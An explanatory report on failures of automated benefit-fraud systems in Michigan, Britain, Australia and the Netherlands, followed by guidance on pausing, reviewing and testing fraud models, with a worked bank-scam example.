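The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The results appear in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017). The numbers in the last column are calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
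| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 85% is therefore the error rate for fraud accusations, and the error rate for overpayments was lower.

Investigators did better than the computer, but they still got more than four in ten cases wrong. In an interim count reported in the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), averaged wages led to 72% of the reversals among cases that involved staff. This partly explains the investigators' errors, because someone who starts from a false weekly wage can easily reach the same false conclusion as the computer.

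The reviewed and appealed cases together involved 49,910 people, some of whom had more than one case. By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court also approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, as Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). Bauserman had filed the lawsuit behind the settlement more than eight years earlier.

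### Why nobody stopped it sooner

A 2021 ruling in *Cahoo* by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes who could have intervened. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, could approve any change to MiDAS and received updates every week or two. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the policy group, testified to unsuccessfully recommending against the fraud logic trees. It is unclear whether that advice reached Moffet-Massey or only the previous director. Moffet-Massey testified to being unaware of any problems.

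Some staff were closer to the consequences but had no power to act on them. The head of the unit that collected overpayments could not stop collection. When people called the unit to question a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, even though these callers could have told them that the debts were wrong.

Appeals were another missed signal. The state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The error rate across all findings may have been lower than 92%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But an agency that loses more than 90% of its appeals has good reason to stop and check its other findings.

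In August 2015, staff told Moffet-Massey that the system was finding fraud too often, and the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions. The US Department of Labor warned the following month that federal rules did not allow an automated system to make such decisions. Moffet-Massey disputed this even though the agency had already stopped the practice.

Stopping new automated decisions did not reverse the earlier ones. The state was still taking money from one of the claimants in *Cahoo* in July 2016, nearly a year later. A settlement in another lawsuit eventually required the state to suspend collection under the automated system and review past findings.

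The courts offered only a slow and partial remedy. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit granted Moffet-Massey and Geskey immunity because the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier case had clearly made those procedures unlawful. A year earlier, the Michigan Supreme Court had ruled that people could seek damages from the state itself.

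### Britain's child benefit suspensions

In 2025, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used flight records to look for parents who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the scheme failed after a successful pilot.

HMRC knew that the records included people who had booked a flight but never taken it, and left out journeys by ferry, by train and across the Irish land border. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore checked whether each parent was still being paid by a British employer, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone.

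The experienced staff were not available for the full rollout. HMRC decided the check was too difficult for temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process. The flight data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. From August to October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and then asked them to prove they lived in Britain. Those linked to travel in most of Europe received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

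HMRC staff ordered each suspension by hand, so the decisions were not automated. They acted on a match that HMRC knew was insufficient, without the check that had made it useful. Updated figures in a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026) show that about 14,400 of the claimants were eligible. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly out and return by land, 744 of the 826 claimants were eligible.

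The earliest sign of trouble was a rise in phone calls. In the week of 22 September, HMRC handled calls equal to 8% of its open enquiries. The figure rose to 13% the next week and stayed at about that level. It had reached 10% once in August, when few enquiries were open, so one bad week would have been weak evidence. But if HMRC had paused on 13 October, after two bad weeks, it would have suspended payments to about 10,200 fewer people. Instead, it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, and did not stop until the end of the month.

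No single senior official was responsible for the programme. Operational and policy staff had agreed at a workshop to move the employment check, without a formal assessment of the risks. HMRC measured success by counting ineligible claimants and money saved, with no targets for how it treated eligible families.

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with 50 new cases a week. It restored the employment check, excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, checked the quality of every case, and gave claimants a month to respond before suspending payments. Waiting a month costs little, since child benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, or about £117 a month. If 39 of every 100 claimants prove ineligible, as in the first rollout, and each has one child, the wait costs at most about £4,600 per 100 claimants and spares 61 eligible families a sudden loss of income.

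The flight data are still useful. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC 'must learn lessons' from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, reports that the first rollout saved an estimated £60 million and that the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee called the method promising but the rollout "poorly managed".

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme repeated Michigan's averaging error on a larger scale. From 2015, the government spread people's annual income evenly across fortnights and demanded repayment when the result did not match what they had reported. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method was not consistent with the law. Tribunal members began overturning debts on the same ground in 2017, but the government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, just before it conceded a court case. By then, it had claimed about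 A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. A royal commission in 2023 blamed ministers and senior officials, who had the power to stop the scheme.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority demanded that parents repay entire childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing signature. It also chose applications to check using a risk model that gave applicants higher scores if they lacked Dutch nationality, which the data protection authority later found discriminatory. Parents complained for years, and in 2017 the National Ombudsman called for compensation for more than 200 families in one investigation. The tax authority and its ministers could have changed course then, as could the highest administrative court, which upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January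 2021.

### Finding the fault before choosing the remedy

| Case | Main fault | Early signal | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Rules that presumed fraud, applied to averaged wages | Internal legal advice, overturned appeals, staff warnings | The agency's director |
| Australia | An unlawful method of calculating debts | Legal advice before launch, then tribunal rulings | Ministers and department heads |
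| Netherlands | Excessive repayment rules and a discriminatory risk model | Parents' complaints, then the ombudsman | The tax authority's leaders and ministers |
| Britain | Incomplete travel data, used without an essential check | Claimants' phone calls | HMRC's leaders, though no single official was responsible |

A team that finds a failure should check the data and the rules before it adjusts the model. Ordinary model error, in which a lawful system with sound data predicts badly, was not the main problem in any of these cases. Retraining would have done little for Michigan's claimants, because wage data cannot show whether someone meant to lie. If a rule is unlawful, the organisation has to stop using it, however accurate it is. If the data are incomplete, adding a second source may be enough. The British benefits model that performed worse for claimants aged 35 and over is closer to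 a model error, so retraining it or reviewing more of that group's cases could help.

### Graded responses

An organisation can agree in advance on a range of responses to a failing system, so that staff don't have to invent them during an attack. Stopping the whole system is rarely the best response to a fault in one part of it. The table lists possible responses for a bank or public agency. The exact triggers depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

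| Response | Trigger | Who can order it | Cost to honest customers | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More review in one segment | Overrides or successful appeals rise sharply in one group of cases | Manager on duty | Delays for that group | The cause is known and random checks are back within the error limit |
| Tighter automatic limits | Random checks show too many errors, or too few checks exist to tell | Manager on duty for 48 hours, then the head of fraud | More delays, and more refusals if people can't review the extra cases | Enough checks support the old limits |
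| Simpler rules or an earlier model | The fault began with a new model or data feed, or affects many segments | Head of fraud | Usually more false positives | The repaired model passes a parallel run and a small trial |
| Suspension of automatic decisions | A rule appears unlawful, or serious harm continues and nobody knows why | Any of several named managers, acting alone | Long waits, unless the organisation approves cases by default | An independent reviewer and the responsible executive both agree |
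| Reopening of past decisions | The fault probably affected decisions already made | An executive outside the fraud team | New requests for information, and worry for people whose cases were correct | Every affected person has a new decision, and collection resumes only for confirmed debts |

A fallback has to be ready before anyone needs it. An earlier model works only if its data feeds still exist, and it won't have been trained on recent fraud. Simple rules are easier to keep working, but fraudsters can learn them quickly. If the fallback is human review, the team must have time for the extra cases.

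"Suspension" also needs to be defined precisely, because a merchant that switches off its fraud model can either approve every order or hold every order. A benefits agency should usually keep paying people while it investigates, but a bank facing a wave of instant transfers may have to hold the riskiest ones.

It should be easier to stop a system than to restart it, because a mistaken restart repeats the original harm, while a mistaken pause causes some hours of delay or fraud. A single manager should therefore be able to stop automatic decisions and the letters, penalties and debt collection that follow from them. Staff who answer complaints and appeals need a direct route to that manager. In Michigan, such a route might have brought the errors to someone with authority much sooner.

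### Reopening past decisions

People wrongly accused may have moved, given up or never known about the decision, so an organisation can't rely on them to come forward. In 2016, the Michigan agency mailed one claimant a new decision and the letter came back as undeliverable. If the organisation already has the evidence, it should correct the decision without asking for more. HMRC did this in late 2025, when it checked employment records and automatically restored 5,327 payments.

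Early results from such a review can be misleading. In December 2025, only 8% of HMRC's closed cases were ineligible, but by July 2026 the share was 39%. HMRC had confirmed many eligible claimants quickly, while ineligible cases took longer. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a partial review in Michigan found 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong. In the final review of computer-made findings, the share was 85%.

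A random sample avoids this problem. Suppose an agency has to reconsider 20,000 past refusals. If it fully investigates 200 of them, chosen at random, and finds 60 wrong, it can estimate that between about 24% and 37% of all the refusals were wrong. An error rate in that range is enough to justify stopping collection and reviewing every case.

Returning the money may not repair the harm, since a family that lost its income for two months may have borrowed or missed rent. HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026, it had paid £3,200 in total to 51 of the 14,400 claimants who had been eligible for the suspended payments all along. Fixed compensation for everyone whose payments were wrongly suspended would reach more of them, though some recipients would have lost very little.

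### Testing a replacement

In a parallel run, also called shadow mode, a new model scores live cases while the current system still makes the decisions, so the new model does not affect customers. The team can see how many alerts the new model would raise, whether its data arrive on time, and where it disagrees with the current system.

Analysts can compare a new model with the current one efficiently by checking cases where they disagree, because the cases they decide identically don't affect which one makes fewer mistakes. Suppose they disagree on 400 of 20,000 payments. Analysts investigate 100 of the 400 at random and find that the new model was right about 65 and the current one about 35. Over all 400, the new model would have made about 120 fewer mistakes. The team should also weigh the mistakes by cost.

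A parallel run can't show how analysts or fraudsters will react to the new model, because analysts don't work with its alerts and its decisions never take effect. The next step is therefore a limited trial in which the new model decides all cases for a small random share of customers. The trial should assign whole customers rather than single payments so that repeated attempts reach the same model. The team should decide beforehand what result would end the trial.

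A trial's results apply only to the process that the team tested. HMRC found 54% of the matches it investigated in its pilot to be ineligible, compared with 38% in the rollout. The rollout used longer travel histories and left out the early employment check. HMRC also accepted weaker evidence of eligibility over the phone once problems emerged, so the missing check doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a team that changes the data, the staff or the order of the checks after a trial should run another trial.

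HMRC restarted the programme as a limited trial, which it may have ended too early. By late July 2026, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650, nearly half of them as ineligible. By early September, it had moved the programme to normal operation. The first rollout's figures changed so much as cases closed that 650 outcomes are a weak basis for judging the new process.

### A new scam with normal scores

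In a hypothetical example that combines these steps, a bank's model approves about 300 payments a day of more than $2,000 to new payees. Each day it also sends analysts 100 new-payee payments that are smaller or less certain, and recommends approving them. Analysts normally override about four of those recommendations and stop the payments.

On Monday, analysts stop 12 payments. Chance alone would produce 12 or more on about one day in a thousand. The bank watches ten payment types, so it can expect roughly three false alarms a year. The model's scores look normal because customers are making the payments themselves, on their own phones. The manager on duty confirms that the analysts and their instructions haven't changed, and asks a senior analyst to read the files.

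On Tuesday, analysts stop another 13 payments. The senior analyst's team calls all 25 customers on the numbers the bank has on file. Eighteen say that someone claiming to be from the bank's fraud team told them to move their savings to a "safe account". Four payments were genuine, and three customers don't answer.

These calls reveal the scam but not how many scam payments the model is approving. So the bank also takes a random sample of 150 from the past week's 2,100 automatically approved payments of more than $2,000 to new payees, and calls the customers who made them. Six of the 150 were scams, or 4%, which is twice the bank's limit of 2%. The total among all 2,100 payments could be from about 30 to 180.

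Analysts cannot review all 300 payments a day, because they already receive 450 cases a day and can review only 600. The manager on duty instead tightens the automatic limit for 48 hours. Where the law allows it, the bank holds these payments until the next day and warns the customer about the scam. About 288 of the 300 people delayed each day are honest, so the hold ends automatically unless the head of fraud extends it.

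**Thursday.** Analysts have noticed that victims usually add the payee less than an hour before paying and are on a phone call at the time. The bank's app records phone calls, but the model doesn't use this data. The team turns the pattern into a rule and tests it on the random sample, where it flags five of the six scams and 25 of the 144 genuine payments. The 18 scams from the overrides would be a poor test, because the analysts found the pattern in them.

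At those rates, the rule will send about 60 payments a day to analysts, ten of them scams. The head of fraud approves the rule for four weeks and lifts the hold on everything else. Analysts call each flagged customer back and ask who suggested the payment, since scammers often coach their victims to say that nothing is wrong.

Over the next four weeks, analysts review 1,680 flagged payments and find 240 scams and 1,400 genuine payments. They can't resolve the other 40, so the team leaves those out of the training data instead of counting them as genuine. The head of fraud renews the rule while the team prepares a new model.

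The bank also checks 20 random payments a day from the 240 that the rule doesn't flag. Over 28 days, these 560 checks find five scams. Each check represents 12 payments, so the rule missed about 60 scams and caught about 80% of them all. When the team retrains the model, it gives the randomly checked payments 12 times the weight of the others. Without the random checks, the model would learn that this scam happens almost only during phone calls, because those are the payments analysts checked.

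Meanwhile, the bank calls random samples of customers who had made payments in previous weeks to find out when the scam began. It then contacts everyone who has made a similar payment since then, so that victims can claim their money back and the bank can try to trace it. The team also relabels scams that the bank had recorded as legitimate payments.

In a parallel run, the retrained model scores payments for two weeks without acting on them. It would have flagged 150 genuine payments a day from older phones, because those phones don't report whether a call is in progress and the model treated the missing information as a call. The team fixes this and repeats the run.

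The bank then runs a trial in which the new model decides which payments to flag for a random 10% of customers. The trial lasts four weeks, and the bank waits another six weeks for late reports of fraud. Of 840 payments, 34 were scams, and the model flagged 28 of them (82%). With so few scams, its true detection rate could be between about 66% and 93%, so the trial can't show whether it catches more than the rule. But it flagged only 112 payments in total, while the rule would have flagged about 168, so the bank made far fewer calls to honest customers.

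The model approved the other 728 payments, including six scams. Allowing for chance, the share of fraud among its approvals could be as high as 1.6%, which is within the 2% limit. The head of fraud and an independent reviewer agree to extend the model to half of all customers and then to everyone. The bank switches the rule off but keeps it ready and continues the 20 random checks a day, because scammers can start telling victims to hang up before they pay.
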